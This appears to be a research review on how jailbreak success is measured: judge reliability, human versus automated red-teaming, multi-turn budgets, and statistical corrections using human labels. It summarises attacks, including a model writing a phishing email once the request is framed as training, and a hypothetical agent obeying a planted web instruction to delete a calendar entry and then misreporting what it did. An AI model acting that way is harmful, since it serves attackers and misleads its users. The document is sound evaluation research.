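Owiredu-Ashley studied how reliable judges are during a long attack. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were both the targets and the panel of judges. A fine-tuned Llama model attacked each target once for each of five harmful requests, with at most ten rounds per attack. It received the target's replies but not the judges' scores, so it could adapt only to the target.

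Each judge scored the current reply from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (complete, usable content), and an attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a 4 or 5. Attacks succeeded in four of the 15 conversations (27%).

Three of those four succeeded in the first round, after one message to the target, so they are single-turn jailbreaks even though the test was multi-turn. The fourth is the only conversation in which a later turn changed the outcome. GPT-5.2 refused to write a phishing email but complied after the attacker presented the request as a security training exercise.

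The paper measures agreement as the share of rounds in which two judges gave identical scores. Most disagreements were between scores of 1 and 2, which differ only in whether a refusal was blunt or polite. For instance, GPT-5.2's refusal of the phishing email got scores of 1, 2 and 1. Both scores mean that the attack failed, so these disagreements don't affect the success rate, and judges could often give different scores while agreeing almost perfectly on which attacks succeeded.

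All three judges gave 4 or 5 to the four successful replies, which Owiredu-Ashley takes as a sign of high agreement on clear cases. But a reply needed two high scores to count as a success, so only the third judge's agreement is informative. Owiredu-Ashley also states that using the median of the three scores prevented false positives and false negatives by single judges. That can't be known without human labels, because a judge that the other two outvoted may have been right.

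With 15 conversations, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 52%. Each target model had only five conversations, so the gap between Claude's 40% and the other two models' 20% is a single conversation. The judges scored about 112 replies, all from the same 15 conversations, and only four of those conversations were successes, which is far too few to estimate a judge's recall. Owiredu-Ashley says that none of the percentages should count as stable properties of the models, and that a planned run of 6,000 conversations was too expensive.

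The pilot is more useful for the measurement problems it exposed. The attack model refused to write a message three times, each time against Gemini. Gemini received nothing in those rounds, but they still counted toward the ten-round limit, which makes it look slightly more resistant than it was. Average scores also fell in later rounds, partly because conversations end once the attack succeeds, leaving only those in which the target has not yet complied.

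### Human attackers against defended models

The best-known evidence that single-turn tests understate risk comes from Li and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that runs commercial red teaming. They reported that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time in multi-turn conversations, against defences with reported single-digit attack success rates under automated single-turn attacks. They tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B on 240 HarmBench requests.

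| Defence | Human attackers | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The headline result fits only LAT and CYGNET. On RR the human rate was just over half, and on DERTA the best automated attack reached 35%. The automated rates of zero for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human rate. They ran six automated attacks on the other three defences, and the human rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the rate for all six combined.

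Several things changed at once between the two kinds of test, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of having more turns.

#### Who attacked

The human attackers were experienced professionals, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. They could invent new approaches, choose among three temperature settings and respond to what the model did, while the automated attacks ran with default settings.

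Li and colleagues did not test a group of human attackers limited to one message, though they suggest it as future work. Such a group would have separated the effect of skill from the effect of conversation. About 8% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests used a single turn, or roughly 6% of requests on average. That is a minimum for what these attackers could do with one message, because they had no reason to stop at one.

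#### How many tries they had

Each attacker had up to 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages. If the first attacker only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected the result, another could try again. Attackers could also abandon a conversation that was going badly. One who worked on RR, which tends to produce gibberish when it detects harmful content, reported having to restart or branch off after a single gibberish reply. The transcript of a successful conversation doesn't show how many others failed before it.

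Automated attacks also succeeded more often with more tries. On DERTA, counting a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded raised the rate from 35% to 68%. On RR and LAT, this added only about three and four percentage points, so a few more automated attempts wouldn't have closed the gap there.

*MT-JailBench* measures the effect of tries more directly by running five multi-turn attacks with two budgets. The larger budget follows each attack's original design and allows up to 50 exchanges with the target. The smaller one allows ten, with no restarts. The test scores each attack with the judge from its original method and also with a stricter rule that requires three judges to agree. These are the success rates on GPT-4o for 159 HarmBench requests:

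| Attack | Own judge, 50 exchanges | Own judge, 10 exchanges | All three judges, 50 exchanges | All three judges, 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Chain of Attack looks strongest with its own judge and the larger budget, where Crescendo comes fourth, but Crescendo comes first with three judges and the smaller budget. The smaller budget lowered ActorBreaker's success rate by 34 points on GPT-4o and 36 on Llama 3 70B, but made little difference to Crescendo's. The number of tries can therefore account for much of a multi-turn attack's success rate, though this varies greatly by attack.

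The extra successes at the larger budget seem to have been about as reliable as the rest, according to the three judges. If the extra tries had mainly produced false positives, the judges would have confirmed a smaller share of the successes at that budget. Across the five attacks and four target models, the confirmed share was higher at the smaller budget in ten cases and lower in the other ten. On GPT-5, for example, the smaller budget lowered Chain of Attack's success rate from 81% to 46% by its own judge and from 21% to 11% by all three, so the judges confirmed about a quarter of its successes at either budget. The three judges could still share mistakes, in which case more tries would produce more false positives that all three accept.

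The confirmed share depends much more on the attack and the judge that came with it. On GPT-4o, the panel confirmed 87% of Crescendo's reported successes and 20% of Foot-in-the-Door's. These percentages don't measure precision, because the panel also excludes a real success if just one of its three judges misses it.

A lenient judge can also weaken an attack. If the attack stops as soon as its own judge reports success, it never sends the follow-up message that might have produced a fully harmful answer. Foot-in-the-Door might have scored above 17.6% if a stricter judge had guided it, but rescoring the saved conversations can't show whether it would have.

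#### How the results were scored

Scoring probably explains little of the gap in the Scale study, and may have narrowed it. An attack counted only if a human reader and GPT-4o both classified it as successful. Human attacks needed approval from both the attacker and a separate reviewer before GPT-4o filtered them, while automated attacks needed only one human approval.

GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that people had approved. Without that filter, the human success rate would have been about 58% on RR, 85% on LAT, 93% on DERTA and 77% on CYGNET.

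The rates for the automated attacks may also be too high. They correspond to exactly 464 successes, which is also how many automated responses GPT-4o flagged before the human check. GPT-4o had wrongly flagged some of them, including partial answers and harmful text unrelated to the request. Either 464 is actually the number that survived the check, or the published rates still count responses that the check rejected, in which case the true automated rates are lower and the gap is wider.

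The attack success rate also depended on when a conversation was considered over. On the public chat site, CYGNET ends the conversation when its harmful-content detector is triggered, but attackers using the programming interface could continue. The published rate of 70.4% excludes everything after the trigger, and including it raises the rate to 77.5%.

### One detector in both modes

The same study comes close to testing one detector against human labels on both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, since it used GPT-4o with the HarmBench grading prompt throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that the detector's recall was very strong on automated single-turn attacks and weaker on human multi-turn ones. If that were right, multi-turn success rates would be too low compared with single-turn rates.

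The evidence for the single-turn side is weaker than it looks. Readers checked 100 random responses that GPT-4o had judged harmless and found no successful attacks. The paper reports this as a false negative rate of 0%, but a false negative rate is the share of successful attacks that GPT-4o missed. The readers measured the share of responses judged harmless that were actually successful attacks. When most attacks fail, that share can be tiny even if GPT-4o misses a large share of the successful ones.

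Six attacks on three defences with 240 requests each should give 4,320 responses, of which GPT-4o flagged 464. Finding none in 100 is compatible with up to about 3% of the other 3,856 being successes, or some 116 misses. Even if all 464 flags were right, recall could be as low as

$$\frac{464}{464+116} = 0.80$$

In multi-turn conversations, GPT-4o accepted 88% to 94% of the jailbreaks that humans had approved. The paper calls this precision, but it is recall, measured against the human approvals. The single-turn check is consistent with any recall between 80% and 100%, and all four multi-turn values fall within that range, so the data don't establish that recall was lower in multi-turn conversations.

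The two modes also used different scoring rules. A conversation had several replies, and it counted as a successful attack if GPT-4o flagged any one of them. That makes it easier for GPT-4o to catch a real success, so its recall on any single reply may have been lower than its recall on whole conversations.

The study also cannot compare false positives. GPT-4o received only conversations that people had already approved, so there were no failed conversations for it to flag by mistake. According to the paper, GPT-4o's precision on single-turn attacks was weak.

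The attackers also differ between the modes. People submit attacks they believe have succeeded, and a reviewer then approves them, which favours clear successes. Automated attacks produce many partial and garbled answers. Even a measured difference in GPT-4o's recall could therefore come from the kind of response rather than the number of turns.

### When the harm is an action

Attacks on tool-using agents are often meant to make the agent take an action, and in those cases the agent's text is only indirect evidence of whether the attack worked.

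Suppose a user asks a calendar agent for a restaurant's opening hours, and the restaurant's web page contains a planted instruction to delete the user's Friday dentist appointment. The agent might write "I've deleted the appointment" even though the calendar software returned an error or the agent never called it. It might also delete the appointment but report only that the restaurant opens at six. A detector that reads only the final reply would count the first case as a successful attack and the second as a failed one, which is wrong both times.

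These errors can depend on the agent's style. In this invented example, two agents each face the attack 100 times and delete the appointment equally often.

| | Talkative agent | Terse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment deleted | 30 | 30 |
| Deleted, and the reply mentions it | 27 | 6 |
| Not deleted, but the reply claims it was | 9 | 1 |
| Success rate from the final reply | 36% | 7% |
| Success rate from the calendar | 30% | 30% |

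Judged by replies alone, the terse agent appears five times as safe as the talkative one. The detector's recall is 0.90 for the talkative agent and 0.20 for the terse one, so each agent would need its own correction. Training an agent to give shorter summaries would lower its reported attack success rate without preventing any deletions.

Checking the calendar before and after the run avoids this problem, but this check can also be wrong. If the owner had also asked the agent to move the dentist appointment, a program that only looks for the Friday entry would count a legitimate change as a successful attack. If the agent deleted the appointment and then restored it, comparing the calendar before and after would show no change. Some harmful actions don't change the recorded state. For example, an agent that reads a private note and includes it in a web search leaves both the note and the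 calendar unchanged.

A log of the agent's tool calls can reveal the leaked note and the temporary deletion, but it still needs careful reading because a logged call may have failed or affected the wrong appointment. Researchers also have to decide whether an attempted deletion counts as a successful attack. It does if they are testing the model's willingness to follow planted instructions, even if the software blocked the deletion, but a test of the whole system, including its permissions, counts only completed deletions.

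A state check also can't assess content. It can confirm that the agent sent an email and to whom, but not whether the email would deceive the recipient. A person, classifier or LLM judge has to read the text to decide that, and classifiers and LLM judges can make their usual errors. Because a program can check the sending and the recipient, the judge has a narrower question to answer than whether the whole attack succeeded.

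## How to check a detector and correct the rate it reports

A researcher can estimate a detector's precision and recall with about 200 human labels per condition, as long as some of the labeled responses are ones the detector did not flag.

1. Write down what counts as a success before anyone reads a response, including what to do with partial answers. This choice can matter more than the detector's errors. On the same multi-turn attacks, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, report success rates of 97.6% to 100% when one critical detail is enough and 66.7% to 78.6% when the answer needs all of them.
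2. In every condition, draw one random sample from the flagged responses and another from the unflagged ones.
3. Hide the detector's verdict, the attack and the target model from the readers. This works only partly, because a role-play answer can reveal the attack that produced it, and readers of a conversation need to see the attacker's messages.
4. Weight each label by the number of responses it stands for.
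5. Report precision, recall and the corrected rate for each condition, with intervals.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector flags 100 of the 1,000 responses in one condition. Readers label all 100, plus 90 drawn at random from the other 900.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 900 |
| Labelled | 100 | 90 |
| Successes among those labelled | 80 | 3 |
| Responses that each label stands for | 1 | 10 |
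| Estimated successes | 80 | 30 |

The estimated success rate is 110/1,000, or 11%, and the estimated recall is 80/110, or 73%. The detector's rate of 10% is close to this estimate only because its 20 false positives offset most of its roughly 30 misses. Without the weights, the same labels would give a recall of 80/83, or 96%, and a success rate of 83/190, or 44%.

The estimate of 30 misses is very uncertain. For 3 successes in 90, the 95% Wilson interval, which works well for proportions with small counts, is 1.1% to 9.3%. This implies between 10 and 84 misses among the 900 unflagged responses. The true rate is then between about 9% and 16%, and recall is between 49% and 89%. Precision has no sampling error here because the readers labelled every flagged response.

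Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged responses, because each of their labels counts ten times. If the readers had found a fourth success among the 90, the estimated rate would have risen by one percentage point and recall would have dropped to 67%. Changing one label among the flagged responses moves the rate by only 0.1 points. If the readers had found no successes among the 90, the detector could still have missed up to 37. If they had labeled 300 unflagged responses and found 10 successes, the interval for the true rate would have narrowed to between 9.6% and 13.4%.

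All of this depends on drawing the samples at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what a random sample makes probable from what the labels alone establish. Here the readers found 83 successes and left 810 responses unread, so the labels alone establish only that the rate is between 8.3% and 89.3%.

Reviewers can save work by dividing the unflagged responses into smaller groups, for instance by the detector's score. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where an LLM judge is reliable. This saves the most work when the judge's reliability differs widely between groups and the reliable group is large. The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, as long as it separates groups with different error rates. But reviewers still need to label some responses in the group that looks easy. If 800 of the 900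 unflagged responses look like plain refusals and nobody reads any of them, a 2% miss rate in that group would leave 16 successful attacks uncounted.

Testing five attacks on four models with 190 labels per condition would require 3,800 labels. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 labels for the same number of combinations, so it could have used a design like this with fewer labels than it collected.

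When an attack tries each request many times, responses to the same request are not independent, and an interval calculated as if they were would be too narrow. One solution is the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random redraws of the data. Fiedler recommends redrawing the unit that matches the design of the test, which here would be whole requests. Estimating a rate per request also requires several labelled positives for each request.

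### Two published checks

*Lumen-bench* (2026), a multilingual test of models that call tools, includes an example of reweighting. An LLM judge classified 94.8% of 16,822 responses as harmful. One person labelled 83 Portuguese responses, sampled separately from each of the judge's four categories. Weighting those labels to match the full set gives an estimated harmful share of 82.5%, with an interval from 69% to 93%.

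In this case, most of the uncertainty comes from the flagged responses, because nearly all responses are flagged. The person labelled 45 of them, which stand for about 15,900. The judge's recall was 95% in the labelled sample, but weighting would raise it to roughly 99%, because unflagged responses make up 46% of the sample and only 5% of the full set. *Lumen-bench* acknowledges that the labels can't rule out bias from the single rater or show how the judge performs in other languages.

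*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used blind labelling to check its judge, Llama Guard 3. Two raters labelled responses without seeing the model, the experimental condition or the judge's verdicts, which were kept in a separate file. The judge matched the raters' consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses (kappa 0.90), and all five errors were false positives.

The paper concludes that its results for defences are therefore conservative. That follows only if the judge overcounts at least as much with the defence as without it, and errors pooled across both conditions can't show that. The success rates from human labels, given separately for each condition, are more useful. On the model Falcon-Mamba, one attack succeeded on all 20 labelled responses without the defence and on none of 18 with it, but with only 18 responses, the true rate with the defence could still be as high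 as about 18%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. For an attack success rate, let *E* be the detector's verdict and *Y* the human label, each 1 or 0. The detector scores *N* responses that nobody labels and another *n* that people do label. The estimate is

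$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(E_j-Y_j)$$

The first term is the reported rate, and the second is the detector's average overcount on the labelled responses. The 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{E-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{E}}{N}}$$

where the two σ² terms are the variances of *E* − *Y* and of *E*. When *N* is large, the width depends almost entirely on how often the detector and the readers disagree.

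Suppose a detector flags 10% of 10,000 unlabelled responses. In a random sample of 200 other responses, it flags 20, while people find 22 successes. Four of the detector's flags are false positives, and it misses six successes. The detector therefore undercounts by one percentage point in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 11%, plus or minus 3.2 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 11%, plus or minus 4.3 points. Matching the narrower interval without the detector would take about 380 human labels.

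The method makes no assumption about the detector's accuracy, but in its basic form it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same distribution. The labels in the earlier example break this assumption, because readers labelled every flagged response but only a tenth of the others. Without weights, the formula would give a success rate of about 1% instead of 11%.

The detector must also be independent of the labelled responses used for the correction, so researchers can't tune its prompt or threshold on them. An attack that used the detector's score in its search is a smaller problem if people label a random sample of the responses it produced, because the second term will then include any detector errors that the attack exploited.

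A poor detector can make the interval wider than human labels alone would. A refinement called PPI++ therefore adds a weight λ, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes in this form:

$$\hat p = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-\lambda E_j)$$

Setting λ = 0 leaves the detector out of the formula, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, and a suitable choice makes the variance no larger than with human labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.75, and the margin drops from 3.2 to 3.0 points.

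Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, PPI++ doesn't divide by *r* − *f*, so a weak judge affects its estimates less. In Fiedler's simulated comparisons of two models, PPI++'s 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage even when the judge was poor. However, PPI++ generally needs separate labels for each model. Rogan–Gladen can reuse one set of error rates if they are the same for every model, but checking this also requires labels from every model, which offsets some of the labeling saved. Fiedler recommends reporting *r* − *f* for each model and the difference in *r* − *f* between models, both with intervals. If the interval for the difference includes zero, sharing error rates may be defensible, but the interval could also include zero because the sample is small.

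### Scoring an answer in parts

A more accurate detector would leave less to correct. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits each harmful request into at most five weighted sub-questions. It removes irrelevant sentences from the response, matches the rest to the sub-questions, and scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. In one of the paper's examples, a supposed bomb recipe lists baking ingredients. It scores 0 for materials (weight 0.35), 0.25 for assembly (weight 0.45) and 0 for detonation (weight 0.20), for a weighted total of 0.11. Totals up to 0.25 count as failures, and totals of 0.75 or more count as full successes.

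Three annotators labelled 400 responses as failed, partially successful or successful. When partial successes counted as successes, JADES matched the annotators' majority label on 98.5% of responses, while none of the five existing detectors that Chu and colleagues tested reached 89%. When the three categories were kept separate, JADES matched the majority label on 86.3% of responses.

Mu reran JADES on this dataset with a different judge model and found 92.3% agreement. Mu's published scores imply about 211 successes in the set, but Chu and colleagues counted 255, so the two tests may not have used identical labels. On the 330 responses from the other dataset Mu used, agreement was 95.2%. JADES was still the best of six detectors on both sets, but the 98.5% figure seems too high to expect in other set-ups.

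Chu and colleagues then rescored known attacks on 100 requests. The table compares JADES with the judge from JailbreakBench. LAA is an adaptive attack that makes the model follow a rigid answer template, JailbreakChat is a ready-made role-play, and DSN is a variant of GCG.

| Target | Attack | JailbreakBench judge | JADES, partial or full success | JADES, full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | DSN | 95% | 71% | 15% |
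| Vicuna | JailbreakChat | 90% | 63% | 5% |
| Vicuna | LAA | 89% | 57% | 8% |
| Vicuna | GCG | 80% | 59% | 15% |
| Vicuna | PAIR | 69% | 38% | 2% |
| Llama 2 | LAA | 90% | 49% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | LAA | 93% | 69% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | LAA | 78% | 72% | 10% |

On Vicuna, the adaptive attacks lose the largest share of their reported successes. PAIR keeps 55% of its original rate and LAA 64%, compared with 70% to 75% for the other three. Chu and colleagues say PAIR's rate drops because its rewriting changes what the prompt asks for. In their example, the original request asks for a date rape drug, but PAIR's prompt asks about a chemical compound with sedative effects. This supports the idea that attacks that repeatedly reword a request drift away from it.

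The target model matters at least as much, though. The JailbreakBench judge makes Llama 2 look more vulnerable to LAA than GPT-4, with success rates of 90% on Llama 2 and 78% on GPT-4. JADES reverses the order, with 49% on Llama 2 and 72% on GPT-4. LAA therefore keeps only 54% of its rate on Llama 2, compared with 92% on GPT-4.

The rates in the full-success column are probably too low, because JADES downgraded 48 of the 117 full successes in the validation set to partial ones. Human labelers rated 46% of the successes in that set as full, yet Chu and colleagues conclude from the low rates that partial successes dominate.

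*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets the scoring points in advance. Each of its 200 harmful questions has a list of details, 4.3 on average, that a useful answer would contain, and six safety experts reviewed the lists. An LLM judge checks which details are present. This gives the judge less to interpret, and the variance between different judge models' scores fell by at least 76% compared with existing LLM judges.

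The best of the ten attacks that Huang and colleagues tested scored about 30%, although earlier papers had claimed over 90% for some of them. The two numbers measure different things. Huang and colleagues use "ASR" to mean the average share of scoring points that the responses contain. If every response contained one of four points, the score would be 25%. A yes-or-no judge that accepts partial answers would report 100% for the same responses, and one that requires complete answers would report 0%. The questions also differ from those in the earlier papers, so the drop doesn't measure how many earlier successes were false.

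To check the judge, two experts labelled 700 random instances. They agreed with each other on 93.4%, and the main judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with one expert on 97.1% and the other on 94.9%. Most attacks scored below 20%, so if the instances were individual scoring points, a judge that always answered "absent" would also have high agreement with the experts. Huang and colleagues don't report kappa, which would correct for chance agreement. The check also doesn't test whether the lists contain the right details.

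Neither paper tested its detector on a multi-turn conversation. Both included PAIR, which is adaptive but single-turn. Mu's second dataset contains responses to Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, but Mu doesn't give separate results for it. Scoring in parts could suit conversations well. A detector could look for the biscuit recipe's ingredients, weights and baking time anywhere in the transcript, even if they came out over several replies. This is untested on real attacks, which have long transcripts that include the attacker's own text.

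### Limits of human labels

Readers' mistakes matter most among the unflagged responses. In the worked example, if readers wrongly marked 2% of failed attacks as successes, they would make about 1.7 such mistakes in the 90 unflagged responses. This would add about 17 nonexistent misses to the estimate, more than half of the 30. A second reader could check the three supposed successes in a few minutes. Finding successes that the first reader overlooked takes longer, because someone has to reread the other 87 responses.

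Many readers also lack the expertise to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Chu and colleagues avoided this problem by using 50 questions that have definite answers on Wikipedia. Two annotators who could consult those answers agreed on all 200 responses. JADES matched their labels 85% of the time without a fact-checking step and 97% of the time when it could look up individual claims. This approach can't cover requests that have no trustworthy public answer, which may include the most dangerous ones.

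Even expert readers may apply different criteria. Wan and colleagues counted a response with hacking steps as a success even if the steps would not work, whereas JADES with fact-checking gives wrong steps a lower score. A detector that agrees with one set of labels could therefore do badly on the other. Reports of agreement with humans need to include the instructions the humans followed.

Labels also go out of date, because a new version of a commercial model could decline requests in a different style. Differences in refusal style gave Brugere and colleagues' keyword list very different error rates under two defences. The validation set for JADES comes from Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the 98.5% agreement on it is weak evidence of how JADES would perform on models from 2026.

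Changing the judge can cause similar problems. When Chu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini inside JADES, the verdicts matched on 97% of responses. With GPT-4.1 they matched on only 61%, because GPT-4.1 often refused to process the harmful text. Researchers can catch this failure by running the new judge on responses they have already labelled. When the target model changes, they need to label new responses, because the old ones contain no examples of how the new model refuses.
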